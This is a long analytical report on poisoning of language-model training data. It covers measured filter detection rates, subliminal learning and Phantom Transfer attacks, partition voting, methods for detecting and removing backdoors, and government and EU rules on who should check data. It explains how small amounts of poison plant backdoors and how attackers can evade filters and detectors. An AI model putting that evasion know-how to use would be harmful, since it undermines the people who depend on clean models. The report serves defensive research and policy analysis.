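The filters removed about 94% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they were not detecting the poison. An attacker can also run the same public filters on a text before posting it and rewrite whatever fails.

Filters that measure how predictable text is should do better against the poison in the 250-document experiment, because each of those documents ended in 400 to 900 random tokens, which would probably look abnormal. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages to get cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims they had planted.

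Another possible signal is agreement between independent sources, such as Carlini and colleagues' rule that a picture and caption must appear together on many websites. This rule is weak against an operator with many sites, and it would discard true information that only one site has, including a lot of technical documentation. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This would miss poison that was already there at the first crawl and would flag every honest new comment. Neither check appears to have published error rates.

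### Measured detection rates

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two other filters on fine-tuning data. One counts words and removes examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in a trusted one. In the other, a language model reads 1,000 examples, lists any suspicious themes and then removes every example that fits one.

The researchers first tried the filters on a known backdoor dataset in which the poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". Both filters caught all of them. The word filter raised no false alarms, while the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples. On a dataset with no poison, the word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the judge 7.8%.

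The word filter works only if the poison has an unusual vocabulary. It caught nothing in a dataset about Israeli dishes from another published attack, even with a clean version of the data for comparison. A judge that was told about the attack caught every poisoned example.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

A low false-alarm rate still produces a huge number of false alarms when nearly all the documents are clean. Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 0.1% of the clean ones:

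*false alarms ≈ 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000*

*poisoned share of flagged documents = 250 ÷ 1,000,250 ≈ 0.025%*

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. One person spending a minute on each flagged document would need about nine years of full-time work to read them all. At the false-alarm rates that Draganov and colleagues measured on clean data, the filters would flag 36 million or 78 million documents, although those rates are for short fine-tuning examples and may not apply to web pages.

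A curator can't check this many flagged documents by hand but can delete them all. Losing 0.1% of a corpus does little harm. The FineWeb team had already discarded more than half of its extracted text because it was low-quality or duplicated. Even a false-alarm rate of several percent might be acceptable, unless the filter removed most of the text on some subject the model needs to learn.

If the curator deletes everything the filter flags, the amount of poison the filter misses matters most. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. A filter that caught 60% of the poison would reduce 250 documents to 100 and might stop the attack. An attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents, so that 250 survived. They would need 2,500 against a filter that caught 90%, and 25,000 against one that caught 99%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters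 need near-perfect detection because so little poison is enough. That is true if planting text is easy, but even an imperfect filter makes the attacker do more work.

Thorough screening also takes a lot of computing. A language model needs roughly a third as much computing to read a token as to train on it, so screening the data with a model as large as the one being trained would add about a third to the computing required. This is one reason curators use much smaller classifiers on web text, although these are worse at recognising subtle falsehoods.

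### When the data looks harmless

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a dataset can change a model's behaviour even if nobody can find anything wrong with the examples, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything else. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. A filter for mentions of cats would find nothing, because the signal is in which numbers the teacher produced.

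The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The transfer worked only within a range of add-on sizes, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. In one case, a version of the model Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on but only 10.3% with the largest.

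The student's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also had to be the same in training and testing. With an empty system prompt, the 50.4% figure fell to 12.9%. The teacher and student usually had to be the same model or closely related models. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect almost vanished when Qwen trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

An attacker who publishes a dataset can't control any of these conditions, so subliminal learning in its original form is an unreliable attack. However, Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover all of the 2025 results, because Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models through OpenAI's service, which does not disclose its method.

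Draganov and colleagues made the attack more practical by replacing the numbers with ordinary questions and answers. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 words and phrases linked to the target, or in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers look bland. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher replied, "A software intermediary."

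Students trained on these answers still came to favour the target, even when they belonged to a different model family from the teacher. The strength of the effect varied widely. For a dataset favouring Ronald Reagan, the success rate was 96% in one Qwen model and 6% in a Gemma model. The filters that had caught every "BadMagick" example caught almost none of this poison:

| Data | Flagged by word filter | Flagged by judge |
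|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" backdoor | 100% | 100% |
| Four Phantom Transfer datasets | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| The same, with the filters tailored to the attack | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data (false alarms) | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Neither filtering the data nor rewriting the answers reliably removed the effect. After training on the pro-UK data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of its answers when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the examples, in 56% when the informed judge had filtered the data, and in 44% when another model had paraphrased every answer.

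The researchers had already used the judge model to remove revealing answers when they made the datasets, so it unsurprisingly found little afterwards. But a classifier trained on poisoned examples also failed to stop three of the four attacks. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would do better.

This attack also needs far more poison than a simple backdoor. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Adding trusted examples should therefore weaken the attack, though it did not weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. The publisher of a machine-written dataset could carry out this attack, but not a stranger who can alter only a few rows.

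### Partition voting

Filters have to recognise a bad example to remove it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead proposes partition voting, which limits how much any one example can affect the output of a model that sorts things into categories. The developer divides the training data into many parts and trains a separate model on each. A hash computed from each example alone determines which part it goes into, so adding one example never moves another. The models vote, and the answer with the most votes becomes the output.

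Suppose the winning answer has *A* votes and the runner-up has *B*. A new poisoned example enters only one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *p* poisoned examples, the winner still has at least *A − p* votes and the runner-up has at most *B + p*. The answer therefore cannot change as long as:

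*A − p > B + p, or p < (A − B) ÷ 2*

For example, 1,000 models vote on whether an email is spam, and spam wins by 660 to 340. If an attacker adds 159 poisoned examples and each one flips a vote, spam still wins by 501 to 499. With 160, which is half the original margin of 320, the vote could be a tie. Altering an existing example can affect two models, because the old version leaves one model's part of the data and the new version may join another's. The verdict is therefore guaranteed against only 79 alterations.

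The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained without the poison.

The protection voting gives depends on how well each model can learn from its small part of the data. For images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the number was nine added images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train more than one model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already close to the best possible defence if the models learn as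 efficiently as possible from few examples, though this is a conjecture.

This guarantee is impractical for a language model. To guarantee that 250 added documents could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 models, all giving the same answer. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among them would leave about 520 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for only 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original model.

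To train 501 full-sized models instead, the developer would need 130 trillion tokens, almost nine times as many as FineWeb has, and 501 times as much computing as training one. All 501 models would also have to answer every question. Answers longer than a choice from a short list would rarely match word for word, so a vote on them would seldom produce a majority.

Voting is more realistic for a small classifier, such as a spam filter. It works only if most parts of the data are clean, so it would not help with a fully poisoned dataset like those in *Phantom Transfer*.

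### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers routinely test a finished model's knowledge and reasoning, but these tests don't contain the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well on them as clean ones. After further training as agents, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters began their answers with the correct command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean model, so a developer choosing between them on these scores might have picked a poisoned one.

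Asking about the unwanted behaviour directly works better if the behaviour is always present. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and another model judged whether something seemed wrong with the answers. The judge flagged 100% of the evaluations of models with a constant bias towards Reagan. It also flagged 30% of the evaluations of a clean model, so a developer who relied on this test would suspect many harmless models.

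The researchers also made a version that showed the bias only when a prompt contained a trigger. Direct questions were much less effective against this version. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another, could barely distinguish either version from a clean model.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Some methods try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Because models can memorise parts of their training data, Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring pieces of text and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal calculations. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the unwanted behaviour in advance.

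According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but the clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The scanner was less reliable on models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies more. It mainly looks for fixed strings, so it may miss triggers that depend on context.

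*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how a broader trigger can escape this approach. The backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without giving it a subject, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. The related text would not have activated the backdoor and could only have suggested a subject for an investigator to explore.

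A search for one suspicious phrase would miss some triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

The evidence is mixed on whether an investigator can set off a backdoor with something close to its trigger, which would make backdoors easier to find. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful responses. But when Souly and colleagues tested similar-looking triggers, the models' behaviour stayed mostly normal. An attacker would prefer the second kind of backdoor, because it is less likely to go off by accident during testing.

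Researchers can also look for signs of a backdoor inside the model while it processes a prompt. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors that detected when a model was about to misbehave without being given the trigger. They scored above 99% on a measure of how well they ranked dangerous cases above safe ones. Those tests used backdoors created by researchers in a controlled setting, and an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to train a model to evade it.

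Such a detector would run while the model is in use, so it could stop the behaviour even if nobody had found the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents that operate computers. Whatever activates the backdoor, the agent still has to run the attacker's command, so a developer can restrict which commands it may run or require a person to approve the risky ones.

### What clean retraining can repair

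Further training on clean data often weakens a general bias. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both had trained on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. For the smallest model, it shrank only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

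By contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training best in the largest model, so a developer can't assume that clean training will remove a backdoor.

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try to remove it indirectly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The developer first fine-tunes a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger into the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the hidden backdoor will disappear too.

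The researchers ran 115 experiments on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The hidden triggers included place names, languages and network addresses, and the hidden actions included transferring money and deleting files. Adding a second backdoor with a harmless action erased about 56% of the hidden ones. In some other cases, the old trigger still worked but set off the harmless action instead. After the second step, the hidden backdoor succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

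An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the second step removed most of the rest. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that now behaved normally. These traces are a concern because Sanderson and colleagues showed that later poisoned data can revive a dormant backdoor.

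These results all come from one model, in which the researchers had installed the backdoors by fine-tuning, so they may not apply to backdoors from poisoned pretraining data. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

If a developer knows which dataset was poisoned, a more dependable option is to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on that dataset and continue without the poisoned data. For a small fine-tuning dataset, this might take a few hours. If the poison was scattered throughout a pretraining corpus, no clean copy exists, and the developer has to remove the poisoned source and retrain the model from scratch.

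## What governments ask of developers, and who should do the checking

Removing a backdoor from a finished model is expensive and often uncertain, so official advice focuses on keeping poisoned data out. Most of this advice is voluntary, and the laws that bind developers deal mainly with copyright, privacy and bias. The rule in the EU's AI Act that mentions data poisoning doesn't apply until December 2027.

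### The 2025 information sheet

The NSA's May 2025 information sheet, written with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency) and foreign agencies, divides the checking between curators and the organisations that use their data. It says the curator of a dataset distributed as a list of links should attach a hash to every item, periodically download the items again, and remove or flag any that have changed. Users should check the hashes as they download and discard anything that doesn't match.

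The agencies also ask curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. The agencies tell users to "strongly consider" demanding a formal certificate that the data is free from known compromise.

A curator could truthfully give users that certificate for a poisoned dataset if nobody had discovered the poison. The agencies want a much stronger promise from curators, and nobody could responsibly make it about a large web corpus. A curator who made that promise about FineWeb would be vouching for 15 trillion tokens, more than any team could read, from a web full of honest mistakes.

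The agencies are most cautious about web crawls, which have no trusted original version to check against. They advise organisations that can't vet such data not to use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. For a university or a small company, following this advice would rule out FineWeb and most other public pretraining text. Many would fine-tune a large company's model instead, but that model was probably trained on web pages too. The agencies recognise this problem and tell users to seek assurances from the model's developer, but a small customer has little means of checking them.

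The agencies admit that it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering and call the work a "best-effort endeavor". They would like curators and model developers to describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. This request is more useful than the one for a certificate, because a customer could compare measured detection rates.

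Some of the advice is outdated. The sheet recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it, but Souly and colleagues' later experiments suggest that this wouldn't stop a simple backdoor. The sheet also suggests that a gradual change in a system's performance usually means its input data has drifted, while an abrupt change points to an attack, but a backdoor learned in training need not cause either kind of change.

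The sheet is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They can refuse to buy from a supplier who won't provide a certificate, but they have no such influence over a volunteer who gives a dataset away, often under a licence that disclaims all warranties.

### What the 2026 guidance added

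The Australian Signals Directorate led the broader guidance of March 2026, which covers models, software and hardware as well as data. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined it for the revision. The directorate lists advice on quarantining outside data and testing models among the main additions.

Under the guidance, organisations should store a new dataset on an isolated machine, scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to their internal systems only after "verifying a base level of security". This protects well against datasets that attack the software loading them. The guidance is much less definite about poisoned examples, because it specifies neither a test nor a pass mark. It also acknowledges that the effectiveness of AI security tools "can be hard to verify", so a developer could follow the procedure exactly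 and still train on poisoned data.

Governments advise developers to test a model's performance before use and repeatedly afterwards. Developers should also protect the reference data for these tests, since comparing a model's answers with poisoned ones would be worthless. Such tests can reveal general damage but will usually miss a backdoor.

The agencies' advice on suppliers includes AI bills of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* is meant to inform the questions and requirements that organisations put to vendors. A buyer can ask where the training data came from, require a bill of materials, and write security duties and the right to an audit into the contract. This works well with a commercial supplier, but a developer who downloads a free dataset usually has no contract in which to set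 such terms.

The guidance also recommends data from "trusted and reputable providers", but its section on models says to treat everything from the web as untrusted. A web corpus such as FineWeb fits both descriptions, because the team may deserve trust for how it filtered the pages, but strangers wrote them.

### What the EU AI Act says about poisoned data

The AI Act's main rules on training data cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide university admissions or judge whether someone should get a loan. The rules apply to providers, the Act's term for companies that put these systems on the market. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for dealing with its origin. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible,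 free of errors and complete".

Article 10 deals with bias in detail but never mentions poisoning. A regulator might treat a poisoned example as an error, but that would be hard to argue for the answers in *Phantom Transfer*, which could change a model's behaviour as a group even if each one was accurate.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Article 15 lists data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address with technical measures "where appropriate".

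The Act therefore requires providers to take suitable precautions, not to guarantee clean data. Nolte and colleagues argue that it allows for some remaining risk, because no provider can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences. They also note that the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental faults but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a slightly lower standard where the provider has less control.

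Under this wording, a thief who replaces a curator's files is clearly an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether a curator who openly publishes poisoned examples is one, since the provider chose to download them. The cyber security paragraph also requires only technical solutions, as Nolte and colleagues point out, although many useful precautions are organisational, such as deciding who may approve a new dataset.

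A European standard may settle the second question. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft that covers organisational and technical solutions and names attacks on the training dataset. Once the Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. For most companies, the standard's details will probably matter more than the Act's brief wording.

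These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in preparing the standards.

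Even after those dates, Article 15 won't cover a general chatbot unless someone builds it into a high-risk system. Article 55 requires adequate cyber security for the most powerful general-purpose models but doesn't mention data poisoning. The companies that train on the most web text therefore have no explicit duty under the Act to protect that text from poisoning.

### Public summaries of training data

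Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some other paperwork but not from this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

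The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. It justifies this mainly by citing the rights of copyright holders and of people whose personal data is in the training material, though it also mentions researchers who study the risks of training data.

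The training-data summaries could still help after an attack. If a curator withdrew a poisoned dataset, anyone could search the summaries for its name. A company that modifies another provider's model, and counts as a provider itself, must name the original model and describe the data it added. An investigator could follow those references from one model to the next.

The detail that providers must disclose about their training data is better suited to copyright claims than to a search for security risks. Providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and the duty to name public datasets applies mainly to large ones. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor by altering 90 examples, so a small fine-tuning dataset can matter for security and still go unnamed.

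Most providers that crawl the web must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. If a company crawled as widely as Common Crawl did in August 2026, its list would contain about 3.3 million domains and leave out almost 30 million. An expired domain with a few hundred pages would probably be among those left out. Smaller companies only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

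Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report searching for summaries in January 2026 and finding four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss Apertus project, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though it did not claim to be the required summary.

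The researchers scored each document on 242 points. Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft's answer to the question of whether it had used data collected from the web was that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how clearly and completely a provider filled in the form. The researchers did not compare the answers with the data each model was trained on. The Commission's AI Office doesn't plan to check individual works either, so a provider could leave out a dataset with little risk of discovery. The search also took place before the Commission could impose fines, and large companies may have become more cooperative since.

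California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, when the developer collected it, whether the developer cleaned or altered it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022. It doesn't require developers to say whether they looked for tampering, and a developer that reports "cleaning" its data could have only removed duplicates.

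### The British code and the Chinese standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is voluntary but deals more directly with poisoned public data. It acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoning after training, if at all. It therefore tells them to record where they got public training data, including each page's address and when they collected it. If someone later reports a malicious website, developers can check whether its pages were in their data.

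Keeping a record of where and when each piece of data was collected is realistic because developers don't have to recognise poisoned data in advance. It also takes little extra work, since crawling software normally records these details and FineWeb already includes an address and date with each row. Developers only have to keep them through every later stage of filtering and merging. However, the record won't help if nobody reports the attack.

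China's national standard on the security of training data for generative AI, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect in November 2025 as a recommended rather than mandatory standard. The same standards committee had already told companies, in a 2024 technical document on generative AI services (TC260-003), to avoid any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. Companies also had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% of them had to be acceptable.

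Numerical tests are easier to enforce than a request for appropriate measures. These ones target content such as discrimination and material that Chinese law prohibits, and they would almost never detect a small poisoning attack. If 250 documents in a corpus of a billion were poisoned, the chance of finding even one in a random sample of 4,000 would be:

*4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%*

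Even a reviewer who came across one might not recognise it, and the corpus could still pass with up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample.

### Who should do the checking

Curators seem the natural choice to check a dataset. They see the data before anyone else, know where it came from, and can correct it once for every user. Only they can hash an image as it was when they selected it, which is why the NSA and its partners say certification must start with them.

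Many curators are volunteers, students or small non-profits that earn nothing from their datasets. If they became legally responsible for every malicious row, the careful ones would be the most likely to stop publishing, while attackers would continue under false names. The AI Act largely avoids this problem. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give the provider, but it exempts those who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exemption would probably cover many public datasets.

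Hosts have more money and more control over what users do by default. Hugging Face could turn on hash checks in its loader, warn users about unsigned revisions, and permanently retire every abandoned account name. These measures would protect even developers who never read security guidance, and they wouldn't require Hugging Face to judge whether a passage is poisoned.

Holding a host responsible for every example in a million datasets would be unreasonable. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must deal with reports of illegal content, but governments can't impose a general duty to monitor everything users upload. Poisoned text may also be legal. A false statement about a company's products might break the law, but a thousand documents that link a file path to a download command look like poor technical writing.

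The agencies give final responsibility to those who train and fine-tune models. The AI Act takes the same view of high-risk systems, and its recital on cyber security, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that their providers should take suitable protective measures. This is reasonable because these companies choose the data, often profit from the result, are the only ones who can test the finished model, and know what it will be used for. A few false statements about medicines matter far more in a system for hospitals than in one that writes advertising slogans.

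The objection to making developers check the data is that thousands of them would have to repeat the same work, and many are no richer than the curators. A two-person company that fine-tunes an open model can't investigate the data the model was originally trained on. It can test its own product and limit what the product may do, but it depends on the original developer for everything done before fine-tuning.

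The fairest way to divide responsibility for checking data is by what each group can know and afford. Curators can reasonably provide hashes, sources and an honest description of their filters. Hosts can automate those protections and pass on warnings. Companies that sell models should pay for expensive screening and answer for the harm their products cause, including harm from data they got for free.

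### What the proposals would cost

Some of the agencies' requests cost almost nothing, while others are beyond any volunteer. These estimates combine figures from earlier sections with simple arithmetic.

| Proposal | Who does the work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a 32-byte hash for each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images | Curator | 187 gigabytes of storage |
| Discard images that fail a hash check | Developer | 62% of the images still online in CC-3M |
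| Download a 300-terabyte image collection again to look for changes | Curator | Four weeks at one gigabit per second |
| Look at the 183 million changed images in LAION-400M for five seconds each | Curator | More than 130 years of full-time work |
| Screen pretraining text with a model as large as the one in training | Developer | About a third more computing |

The NSA advises rechecking links periodically, but it is hard to tell which changes are malicious. Most changed images are harmless, so a curator who followed the advice would probably delete them all rather than search for the malicious ones. That would be safe, but it would shrink the dataset at every check.

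Screening text with a small model is more affordable. Reading a token takes roughly two calculations for every parameter, so a model with one billion parameters could screen FineWeb with:

*2 × 1 billion × 15 trillion = 3 × 10²² calculations*

A chip that sustained 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 21,000 hours, which would cost around $52,000 at $2.50 an hour. A large company could easily pay this, but a volunteer could not. If 1,000 developers each did the same job separately, together they would spend $52 million.

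It would make sense for companies that rely on the same public dataset to pay for one screening and share the result. But they would then all depend on a single filter, as they would with central scanning by a host. They could reduce this risk by also running cheaper checks of their own and keeping the methods secret.

The public summaries cost much less than screening. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source teams can publish them, well-funded laboratories surely can too. This is persuasive about the paperwork, but less so about the risks of disclosure. Apertus had already committed to openness, whereas a company that keeps its sources secret might, by publishing a summary, reveal information to competitors or to copyright holders who want to sue.

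### Open and closed datasets

Publishing a dataset and its filters helps attackers choose which domains to buy, predict when the next snapshot will be taken, and write poisoned content that will pass the filters. Attackers can also train a small model on the public data to test whether an attack works.

Attackers lose much of this advantage when a dataset is closed. If a laboratory stores its own copies of web pages, nobody can change those copies by buying the pages' domains later. If it writes its own fine-tuning examples, a stranger can't alter them by stealing a curator's access key. And if it keeps its filters secret, attackers have to guess what will get past them.

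Secrecy does little to stop someone who puts text on the open web, because private crawlers visit the same sites as Common Crawl's crawler. People who run a network with thousands of machine-written articles don't need to know which companies will collect them.

Keeping a dataset secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for problems. Because the list of links in LAION-5B was public, Thiel could find the ones that led to abuse images, and Carlini and colleagues could measure how many of its domains were for sale. A company might find similar faults in a private dataset and correct them quietly, but outsiders could not verify this. The lack of public scandals about closed datasets is therefore poor evidence that they are cleaner.

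However, a public dataset is safer only if someone has the time and money to examine it. LAION-5B had been public for well over a year before Stanford's report.

Some curators blame copyright lawsuits for growing secrecy about training data. In June 2025 EleutherAI, which assembled The Pile, released the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, wrote at the time that lawsuits had made companies far less open about their training data without much changing what they used. She was defending research rather than addressing poisoning, and EleutherAI has an interest in the argument because it publishes data. If she is right, the companies whose data is hardest to inspect will strongly resist disclosure laws that mainly help people to sue.

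EleutherAI's new collection reduces the legal risk of sharing training data openly, but it could still contain poisoned data. It includes Wikipedia text, which strangers can edit, and public computer code, which strangers can contribute, and an open licence doesn't reveal the author's intentions.

The NSA and its partners want assurances backed by evidence, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends models whose developers disclose their data sources and known limitations. These security agencies have not asked companies to publish their datasets, though the Olmo 3 team released its own.

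Regulators could inspect closed data in private. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including how they obtained, selected and filtered their training data. The Act protects any trade secrets they hand over. This documentation could reveal more than a public summary without helping attackers, but the regulator would need staff who can judge it. Most open-source models are exempt from this duty, which is reasonable only if their developers publish the data as well as the model.

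In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that on 24 August the office sent leading laboratories formal requests for details of their security practices. It is not publicly known whether those requests covered training data.
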